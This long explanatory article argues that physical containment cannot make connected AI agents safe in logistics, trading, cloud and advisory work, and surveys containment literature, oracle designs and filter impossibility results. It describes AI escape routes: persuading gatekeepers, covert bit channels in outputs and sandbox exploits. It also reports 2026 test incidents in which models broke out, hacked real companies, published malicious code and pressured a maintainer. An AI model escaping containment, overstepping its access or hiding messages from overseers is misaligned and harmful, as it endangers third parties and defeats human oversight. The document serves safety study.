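# Why physical containment fails for AI in logistics, cloud infrastructure, trading, advice and scientific discovery, and what engineers can use instead

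## What physical containment is and when it works

Physical containment means keeping a hazard away from people and other systems with walls, distance or disconnected hardware. Engineers rely on it for nuclear reactors, dangerous pathogens, industrial machinery and the computers that run power stations and factories. It appeals partly because it depends very little on what happens inside. For example, a steel shell holds back steam no matter why the pipe broke. AI safety researchers have long asked whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence, under names such as AI boxing, AI confinement and AI containment.

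Physical containment is hard to apply in five kinds of work where an AI system is useful because it changes things outside its containment. In cloud infrastructure, it starts, stops and reconfigures the rented servers that run other companies' software. In logistics, it routes freight, orders stock and books carriers. In trading, it places buy and sell orders on financial markets. As a strategic adviser, it recommends courses of action to executives or officials, who then decide. In scientific discovery, it proposes molecules, materials or experiments for laboratories to make and test.

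Why a wall helps less in these jobs is easier to see after a look at places where walls work well.

### Four hazards behind walls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, defines a containment building in its glossary as an air-tight building around the reactor, its coolant pumps, its steam generator and any other piping that might release fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, in an accident. According to the European Nuclear Society, a pressurised water reactor typically has a steel containment sphere about 50 metres across with walls 30 millimetres thick, inside a concrete dome up to 2 metres thick. Valves on the outgoing pipes close rapidly, and people and equipment pass through locks.

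Even this building leaks, so operators measure how much. US design criteria require an "essentially leak-tight barrier", but a 1965 history quoted in the NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* says that containment "need not be absolute" and that real structures lose a finite amount. At one US plant, according to an NRC document, all the penetrations and isolation valves together may leak no more than 0.125 percent of the building's air mass in 24 hours at a pressure of 59 pounds per square inch, about four atmospheres above normal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set out separate tests for seals, airlock doors and valves. Airlocks had to be tested every six months and after openings in between, while other sealed penetrations could wait two years. When a utility argued for testing airlocks yearly, the NRC replied that an airlock could leak a lot and is more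 subject to human error than the other openings.

The NRC has moved away from requiring a single large shell for newer reactor types. Its background paper describes "functional containment", a set of barriers that together limit the release of radioactive material. In one design, the main barrier is the coating on each particle of fuel.

A laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens must contain a hazard that can multiply if it escapes. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* describes two layouts. In one, staff handle the pathogen inside a line of sealed cabinets kept at lower pressure than the room, so air leaks inward. In the other, they wear pressurised suits with their own air supply and leave through a chemical shower. In both layouts, exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency filters in series, so the second can take over if the first fails. Staff must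 decontaminate all waste and liquid effluent before it leaves. Nobody works alone, and the laboratory keeps a strict inventory of stocks and specimen movements.

Industrial robots need simpler containment, since the main danger is that a heavy arm hits someone. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists fixed perimeter fences, interlocked barriers (opening the gate stops the machine) and sensors that detect a person's presence. OSHA also cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation. Workers may have to stand within the arm's reach during these tasks. In one case, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the arm struck the worker.

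A robot cell no longer needs a fence either, if scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions protect people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a revised international standard allows this. The 2025 US robot safety standard follows the international one and, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), replaces the 2012 edition.

Factories and power stations have often kept their control computers behind an air gap, which means the control system has no network connection to any other system. Data can still cross, but a person has to carry it. A good practical test comes from *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a message to a network security working group, which says that nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physically manipulating something.

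People usually move files to and from an isolated computer on a USB drive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives advice on this in *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025). OT, or operational technology, means computers that control physical equipment. NIST advises staff to encrypt or lock up drives in transit, wipe them before disposal, and verify a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, when they move files. A harmful file can still pass this check, because a matching checksum shows only that the file did not change on the way. Where a plant only needs to send readings out, engineers can install a one-way device, which NIST's *Data Diode* defines as an appliance that lets data travel in a single direction.

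### What the four cases share

Containment works in these places because the hazard has a location, people can get the benefit without letting the hazard out, and crossings of the boundary are few and slow enough to inspect.

Engineers can build a barrier around a hazard that has a known location. Fission products start out in the fuel, a virus sits in a vial, and a robot arm can reach only so far. The plant network fits less neatly, because the hazard is an attacker who could be anywhere in the world. The equipment does have a known location, so the air gap surrounds the equipment and keeps the hazard out rather than in.

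Containment also requires that the benefit can leave while the hazard stays inside. A nuclear power station sells electricity made from the reactor's heat, which can leave through metal tubes while the fission products stay behind. A laboratory sends out data about a pathogen, and a robot cell sends out finished parts. Plant networks used to meet this condition easily, since a control computer can run a pump without the internet, but companies now want the data and remote access as well. *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, a trade-press article from Industrial Cyber, describes self-contained, air-gapped plant networks as no longer realistic now that firms interconnect their systems for productivity.

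Crossings, the points where people, materials or data pass through the barrier, are where inspection happens and where containment tends to fail. A reactor's airlock, a robot's maintenance visit and a plant's USB drive are all openings that people need to do their work. When there are few crossings and they are used at human speed, there is time for a pressure test, a chemical shower or a file check.

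How much leakage is tolerable depends on the hazard. A reactor operator can accept a leak of a fraction of a percent because a smaller release means a smaller dose. A biologist can't reason that way about a virus that spreads from person to person, which is why the WHO manual requires everything to be decontaminated on the way out. Computer systems resemble the virus case more closely, because a single malicious file or stolen password can be enough to cause serious harm.

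### What there is to contain in an AI system

An AI system that a company deploys has several parts, which are rarely all in one place. The core part is the model weights, the numbers that training produces, which determine how the model responds to an input. Weights are data, so anyone with access and enough storage can copy them. The model runs on computers, often in another firm's data centre. Other software gives the model tools, which are programs it can call, such as a database search or a payment form. Permissions (accounts, keys and access rights) determine what those tools can reach. The last part is the system's outputs, such as text, code, forecasts and orders.

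An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. A channel is any route by which a system's output changes something outside it, such as a cable or a person who acts on the system's advice.

A contained AI could escape by persuading people to release it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded people playing gatekeepers to let it out, although they had a monetary incentive to refuse. Others replicated the result. These games were informal, so they can't tell us how often such persuasion would succeed in a real workplace, but they do show that a text conversation can be enough.

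Physical containment of an AI system can be meant to keep the weights in, keep attackers out, or limit the effects of the outputs. It can do one of these jobs well and the others not at all. Suppose a freight company keeps its booking agent's weights on encrypted disks in a guarded building. The weights would be hard to steal. But the agent reads email from carriers, and an attacker could put a prompt injection in one of those emails without going near the building. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an AI reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes.

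A model can also cause harm without an attacker if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned booking agent could reserve trucks that nobody wants, using the connection the company built for booking trucks.

In both cases, guarding the building doesn't change the agent's blast radius, which is the most damage a system could do with the access it has. An agent that can only read timetables has a small blast radius. If the agent is then given access to the company's payment account, its blast radius grows to include whatever the account can spend, even though the building, the disks and the weights haven't changed.

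A fence keeps people away from a robot arm, but it cannot stop a bad command from reaching the arm's controller over a network. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview of the revised international standard for industrial robots, lists cybersecurity requirements among the changes.

### Air gaps and sandboxes

When AI developers call a system "isolated", they often mean that it runs in a sandbox, a software-enforced boundary on what a program can reach, usually on shared or connected hardware. One common form is the virtual machine, a computer simulated inside another computer, with its own operating system and limited control of the real hardware. The term "air gap" is also used loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* counts "logical air gaps" as air gaps, although they use means such as encryption and access rules to separate systems on the same network. They fail Josefowitz's test for an air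 gap because someone could undo them from a keyboard.

Air gaps and sandboxes fail in different ways. An air gap usually fails because of something people do. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers may create unintended connections to get around a technical problem. They also raised a more unusual risk, that a confined AI could signal to outsiders through its hardware's radio emissions. They noted that disconnecting a computer does not stop the system inside from tampering with its test records or the machine it runs on.

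Sandboxes fail because of bugs, and can do so without anyone noticing. For the follow-up paper *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of software vulnerabilities. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. The search is old now, but the argument rests on how often new flaws kept turning up, which suggested that many more remained. The graphics processors that AI models run on make containment harder, because their drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. The guidelines therefore recommend layering different kinds of containment mechanism, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole system.

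### Light, medium and heavy containment

The two papers also contain an early attempt to classify containment mechanisms for AI. Both are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at a human level on most cognitive tasks. The 2016 paper sorts the mechanisms by how much they burden the developer, and the 2017 paper gives most of the examples.

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
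|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, comparable to using a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or convenience | Specialised hardware; outside supervision in real time, with drills; wiping what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, convenience or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; computing only on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

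The definition of "heavy" differs slightly between the papers. The 2017 paper uses it to describe the strength of containment, meaning that developers have strong theoretical reason to believe even a superintelligent system could not get around it. In practice, the two meanings cover much the same mechanisms, because the strongest ones remove nearly everything the system could do. For example, shuffling the yes-or-no answers is meant to prevent the system from using their order to pass a message to the operator.

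An air gap has no clear place on this scale. The 2017 paper lists physical isolation as one category of mechanism, alongside virtual machines and other sandboxes, but does not assign it a level. The 2016 paper notes only that physical isolation places a significant burden on developers.

Babcock and colleagues wrote for researchers testing an AI in a laboratory, who, much like those in a pathogen laboratory, can cut it off from the internet and benefit from what they learn about it. Even there, they called containment "not a long-term solution" and saw it as a way to study a system safely while developers work on making it trustworthy. They also expected competing projects to reject heavy containment, because anyone who adopted it would fall behind. A freight company has a simpler reason to reject it, since a system limited to yes-or-no answers in shuffled order cannot book trucks.

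## The argument that a useful system cannot be sealed off

The freight company's problem is one case of a general argument, which has four premises:

1. In jobs like freight booking or trading, an AI system's value lies in changing things outside its container.
2. A system can only change things outside through a channel.
3. A channel rich enough for the task can also carry harm.
4. No available filter reliably separates good outputs from bad ones.

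If all four premises are true, a company can't keep a system both useful and safe by sealing it off. But a connected system might still be safe enough for another reason, such as a cap on what it can spend.

### Where the argument came from

The argument grew out of a debate about whether developers could make a very capable AI safe by limiting it to answering questions. Researchers call such a system an oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

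*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals of this kind and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that an AI must affect people somehow to be useful to them, so a perfect seal would defeat its purpose. At the very least, people must be able to observe the AI, which already lets some information out.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubted that owners would keep an oracle confined for long. Their main example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Investors with longer horizons also gain from acting before their competitors, and from software that draws on more kinds of information. Trading firms therefore have a reason to adopt each advance in AI quickly and to stop checking every decision. Even a careful firm loses money by waiting for approval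 if its rivals' systems trade without it. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the same wherever the stakes are high, opponents are active and decisions have to be fast, which they thought could include corporate management, fraud detection and warfare.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, listed five reasons why owners might release a system voluntarily: economic benefit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical or philosophical beliefs, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, such as when the owner is close to death. For a freight company or a cloud provider, competition and confidence are the likely ones. They reinforce each other, since every month without an accident makes the remaining restrictions look like a waste of money. Sotala added that an officially confined AI could still control a company if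 the staff no longer dared to go against the AI's advice.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the shortest version of the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete is "safe, but useless". Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and that its developers hope to get new technology from it through her. Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because the developers want something no human could have built alone. In effect, she acts for the AI in the outside world. The AI doesn't need to trick her into opening the box, because any harm would come through the same instructions that the developers wanted her to carry out.

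### What the job needs and what the channel allows

The premise about value is true of all five jobs, but it doesn't establish how much of a connection the value requires, and sometimes very little is enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Yampolskiy's earlier proposal to ask a confined AI only "safe questions", meaning questions that a human could eventually answer without it. In the example, a researcher has two possible cures for cancer and asks which one to pursue first. That one answer could save years of work. Trading requires more frequent communication, since a system that could send only one order a year would be worth very little.

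The premise that a system needs a channel to change anything outside itself is true by definition, but a company can't use it to judge how dangerous a given channel is.

The claim that a rich enough channel can carry harm is almost always true in a weak sense, since a system that can book trucks can book the wrong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that developers lose the safety of containment once they let an AI affect the world at all. That is plausible for an AI that designs machines nobody else understands, but much less so for a booking agent whose only outputs are orders that a clerk can read, and whose account can hire at most 20 trucks a day. Its mistakes can cost the company the hire of 20 trucks a day until someone notices, plus any losses from freight arriving late or in the wrong place. The company can estimate that total before connecting the agent and decide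 whether to accept it.

### Counting bits

Engineers can measure the richness of a channel in bits. A choice among 1,024 answers carries 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A delivery route with 100 stops can be ordered in 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 ways, a number with 158 digits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 525, so a single route carries about 525 bits.

This difference matters because people can review a short list in advance. At a minute per answer, one person could check all 1,024 in about 17 hours and remove any that looked dangerous. Nobody could do that for all the orderings of 100 stops. A delivery route could also, in principle, carry a short hidden message to someone who knew the code, since 525 bits is about 65 characters of text at 8 bits per character.

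The company can shrink that room by, for example, accepting only routes within 1 percent of the shortest one its ordinary planning software can find. If a million routes pass this check, the choice among them carries only about 20 bits.

Bits measure how many different messages a system could send, not how much harm a message could do once someone receives it. A one-bit answer about whether to delete a company's backups can be far more dangerous than a 525-bit route whose worst result is that a driver gets home late. Bits also add up over time, so a system that gives one 10-bit answer a day will have sent more than 525 bits after 53 days.

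A low bit count therefore makes it easier to list everything a system could output. But to find out how bad the worst output would be, someone still has to work out what each output would cause.

### Whether a filter can work

The premise about filters is the weakest of the four. There is a mathematical proof that no filter is perfect for every possible system, but the argument depends on no filter being good enough for a particular job, and whether that is true varies from job to job. In some scientific work, for instance, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so a filter may be good enough.

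*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof, which rests on the halting problem. This is the problem of finding one method that can tell, for any program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no such method exists.

Now suppose that someone has a procedure called Harm, which always gives the right answer when asked whether running a certain program on a certain input will harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues show that Harm would solve the halting problem:

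1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and then, if T stops, carries out an action that harms people.
2. The new program harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
3. Ask Harm about the new program. Its answer also reveals whether T stops on I.
4. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

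To apply this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They call a system containable if a control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need Harm, so they conclude that the containment problem has no computable general solution.

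The theorem concerns a single procedure that must judge every program correctly, so it does not show that any particular program is impossible to judge. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, but accepts that people can fully verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program by reading its source code.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a related point about busy beavers, which are programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size and then stop. No general method can identify all of them. Mathematicians can still identify those of a given size, but the work grows without limit as the programs get bigger. The case of programs with five internal states was still open when the paper came out. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

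The theorem also sets an unusually high standard for containment, because the controller must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that allows only a short list of actions known to be harmless can be as safe as one that blocks everything, and it may still be useful. It will refuse some harmless requests, but a company can often accept that.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a design. It accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, but argues that developers can build particular ones from parts with proven properties. In its simplest example, a judge program checks each output of a model. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a fixed, acceptable one instead, so the combined system always satisfies the judge.

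This works only if the model finishes, because the judge needs an output to inspect. Ordinary neural networks finish because they perform a fixed number of operations on each input. An agent that runs the model in a loop might not, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps.

They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A programmer can easily write a test for whether an order exceeds 5,000 euros, but nobody knows how to write one for whether an order harms anyone. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. For example, an agent could get a large purchase past the 5,000-euro test by splitting it into small ones. Testing the model on every possible input in advance would avoid the need for a judge at run time, but there are far too many inputs to test. An email of 1,000 characters has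 8,000 bits, so the number of possible emails of that length has more than 2,400 digits.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that such guarantees don't last. The paper accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, although the computation might be impractically large. But it proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. This result, too, is about arbitrary systems and arbitrary modifications. A cloud provider can forbid self-modification, freeze the model's weights and repeat its tests before each update. Still, the proof is a good reason not to assume that an old test result applies to a new version.

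Alfonseca and colleagues don't expect methods that work only for limited classes of programs to help with superintelligence. One such method is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers have used it for train scheduling, but a system meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would fall outside those classes. A freight agent's job is about as narrow as train scheduling, but the language model inside it accepts any text a carrier sends. An engineer may be able to verify the payment limit around the model without being able to verify the model itself.

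### Oracles with no reason or no room to manipulate

Some designs avoid the need for a filter. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two oracles that would be both safe and useful under deliberately harsh assumptions. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its escape.

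With the counterfactual oracle, people never read an answer that earns a reward. Usually, the developers shut the oracle down with zero reward and only then look at its answer. Occasionally, a random event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what really happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity the developers asked about, o is the oracle's answer, S is a score for accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. One suitable score is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. Manipulating the reader gains nothing, because the reward is always zero when there is a reader. The oracle does gain from being accurate when the answer stays hidden, and since it can't tell in advance whether that will happen, it should try to be accurate every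 time.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose investors and customers reacted to published forecasts. If a company would have made a profit of 6 without a published forecast, and the oracle published a forecast of 6, the actual profit became 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. A trading firm large enough to move prices by acting on a forecast would have the same problem.

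The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its developers believe to be safe. They might build this list by estimating how long a dangerous message would have to be and allowing only shorter ones. They also have to reward each answer separately. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of individually safe answers that are dangerous in combination.

Two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the developers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can only check the complete answer, the two halves might combine into a 10-bit message that gets both oracles released.

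Neither design relies on anyone recognising a harmful answer, because the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give one and the low-bandwidth oracle's answers are too limited to contain one. They are a serious reply to the argument if developers can measure the outcome, if nobody (including the oracle) can tamper with the scoring, and if training produces a system that pursues the reward its designers wrote down. Developers can't take that last condition for granted, and even if all three hold, an honest forecast can be wrong.

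Both designs only answer questions, which is their main limitation for the five jobs. A logistics company could ask a low-bandwidth oracle which of 1,024 sites would be best for a new depot, but it couldn't use one to rebook 300 containers during a storm, because the bookings would take effect long before anyone could score the answers.

### Barriers that only need to help

Security engineers rarely expect a barrier to be perfect. Vermeer and Heitzenrater apply the same attitude to superintelligence in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, an essay summarising their report for RAND, an American research organisation. They hypothesise that defenders can build safeguards on limits that no amount of intelligence removes, such as those set by physics, information theory and the difficulty of certain computations.

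In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example, two people exchange a secret message that an AI adversary tries to read. As the adversary becomes more capable, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think these measures might "deny, delay, and expose" an attack, so that people have time to respond, but don't claim that any of this gives perfect containment. They also suggest requiring several people to authorise an action together, as a defence against persuasion.

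*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that human attackers have already defeated some of these safeguards. The computer worm Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and a person inside a shielded room can be manipulated. The commentary still warns against dismissing containment. It notes that the human gatekeeper won some of the AI-box games and barriers around dangerous equipment would protect against every AI, including one released by a careless or malicious developer.

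The secret message is an easy case in one respect, because the defenders want the adversary to have no influence at all, whereas a bank that uses an AI system to make payments wants that system to have some influence. Encryption can keep an outsider's AI out of the payment network, but it can't stop the bank's own AI from making a bad payment with a key the bank gave it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has a similar limitation, because the data centres it proposes would make a model much harder to steal or tamper with but would not improve its advice. They would have strict internal partitions and one-way data links to protect models from advanced attackers working for hostile states. RAND says developers could build these centres today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response.

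A barrier that sometimes fails can still lower the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy call confinement a useful first line of defence, despite their doubts about how long owners would keep it. They suggest developing confinement software that is cheap and easy to install. This could help a team that unexpectedly builds a powerful system after spending little on security, if the system is still limited enough for confinement to hold. They also worry that such software would give teams a false sense of security. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the damage after other precautions have failed.

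Yampolskiy's 2020 paper goes further. It calls restricted environments and shut-off mechanisms temporary measures at best, and holds that there is no such thing as partial safety when the possible harm is existential. That may be right about human extinction, but most accidents in freight or cloud computing are much smaller, and halving their number or cost is worth paying for.

### Four ways containment can fail

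People who say that containment has failed can mean very different things, and a stronger wall helps with only one of them.

| How containment fails | What happens | Example | Does a stronger wall help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Nobody can do the job from behind a wall | A booking agent has to contact carriers | No |
| Given up | The owner removes a barrier to save time or money | A trading firm drops human approval to keep up with rivals | No, and a costlier wall may go sooner |
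| Bypassed | Something gets through or around the barrier | A model exploits a flaw in its sandbox | Yes |
| Intact but irrelevant | The barrier holds, and the harm leaves through a permitted output | An adviser recommends a ruinous merger | No |

Companies are connecting their systems. RAND cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI, almost a quarter of which said they were using agents at least moderately. The survey doesn't show that competition was the reason, or that those firms ever had a barrier to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that profit is driving the same trend at AI companies, since an AI that can read email and browse the web earns more than one that can't. They think a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose out to a more reckless one. Babcock and colleagues had expected projects that adopted heavy containment to lose out in the same way.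 A rule that applied to every competitor would help, because no firm would lose business by keeping its barrier, but it wouldn't help contain a booking agent, which has to be online to do its job.

Models have also got past their sandbox restrictions during evaluations and exploited flaws in outside platforms to obtain the answers to their tests, according to *Out of Bounds*, a policy brief summary from the Mexican university observatory Observatorio Global UDLAP. Developers can respond as they would to any other security breach, by fixing the flaws and adding further layers of protection.

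Harm through a permitted output is easier to miss, because nothing about the barrier looks wrong. Suppose a medical supplier's agent misreads a forecast and orders far too little insulin. The agent used the connection the supplier gave it, the order had the correct format, and the sandbox worked as its engineers intended. Nobody might notice the error until a pharmacy runs out of insulin.

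## Finding what can still be isolated and listing the connections that remain

The medical supplier's agent can't order insulin without a connection to the companies that make it, but most of the work on the model behind that agent doesn't need that connection. Engineers can ask whether each stage of the work, including storing the weights and training, testing and deploying the model, could be done without a connection to the outside world.

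OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also varies its safeguards by stage. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it contains models in sandboxes during research, tests and closely monitors those its staff use, and adds protection against misuse once customers have access. The early stages matter more than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development.

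### Storing the weights

A developer can keep unused model weights on a machine with no network connection. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* lists offline servers among the measures OpenAI took against leaks, along with fingerprint scans and a rule that staff need approval to use the internet.

Isolation gets harder once the model runs, because the chips have to read the weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a proposal to keep weights encrypted until a chip loads them and let only authorised chips decrypt them. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI accepted that separating networks is a powerful control but called "airgap" an underspecified term for services that are inherently connected. That seems right, since a model needs a connection to answer customers' requests,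 though a backup copy of its weights can still be kept behind an air gap.

A company that rents its model over the internet does not hold the weights. Its vendor makes these decisions, and the company can only ask about them.

### Testing and the laboratory incidents of 2026

Testing should also be easy to isolate, since a developer wants only the results and can build fake targets for the model to act on. Yet in 2026 OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, all reported that models under test had acted against real people or companies. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

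Of the three cases, only OpenAI's involved models breaking through a working barrier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models got past the software boundaries around them during cybersecurity tests. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some disallowed access around that time. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, then made repairs and restarted its tests. From 10 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. There they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the activity, and it made its involvement public two days later.

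OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green mainly assesses other people's arguments, but bluntly criticizes how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. One team saw suspicious activity in late May and did nothing. In July, security staff rebuilt the affected service without fixing a flaw elsewhere in the system that had been publicly known for weeks. Green also thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agent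 activity on public websites. On this evidence, a sandbox is not enough for models this capable if nobody acts on the warning signs.

Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, quotes security experts who think air-gapped environments may be essential for testing the models with the strongest hacking abilities. A developer can air-gap its tests because it can run the model on its own machines. An outside tester who reaches the model through the developer's servers needs at least that one connection.

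After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude didn't have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests, had left the machines online. The instructions for each test stated that Claude had no internet access.

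The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
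- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the search. By 30 July it had reached two victims, and neither had noticed anything.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it because Anthropic had not known that those runs had internet access either. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

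In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After the assessment, it now thinks the models were also misaligned, because they were reckless and tended to explain away strong evidence that the internet they had reached was real. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so physical or network isolation would have been worth having here even with misaligned models.

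AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, although it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

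In a second incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, a research model used a misconfiguration to get onto the internet. This incident falls between the other types because OpenAI had left a gap and the model exploited it. OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

Each type of failure needs a different repair. Fixing flaws and adding layers suits OpenAI's July case, but it would not have helped Anthropic, which needed someone to check before each test that the machines were offline. AISI needed to reconsider whether its agents should have open internet access, and it now expects staff to justify that access each time.

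AISI also paused its riskiest tests. It explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work by 1 October, after tightening internet access, monitoring tests while they run and reviewing how it designs them. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had hardened the environments where it trains and tests models, improved its monitoring, and set requirements for outside firms that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Kitson reports that Anthropic has also switched off live web access for its internal tests.

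### Training on a stored copy of the web

Training is harder to disconnect from the internet than testing, because developers want models to practise the research and computer work that customers will ask for, and much of that work involves the web. Kurfürst (2026), in *OpenAI přešla na trénink bez internetu*, cites a TechCrunch report that people at AI laboratories had until recently said it was almost unworkable to cut development off from the internet.

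OpenAI trains its most advanced models in what it calls an "offline world", where they use a stored version of the web instead of the live one, according to its announcement of 23 October 2026, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Training had already resumed under the new safeguards on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

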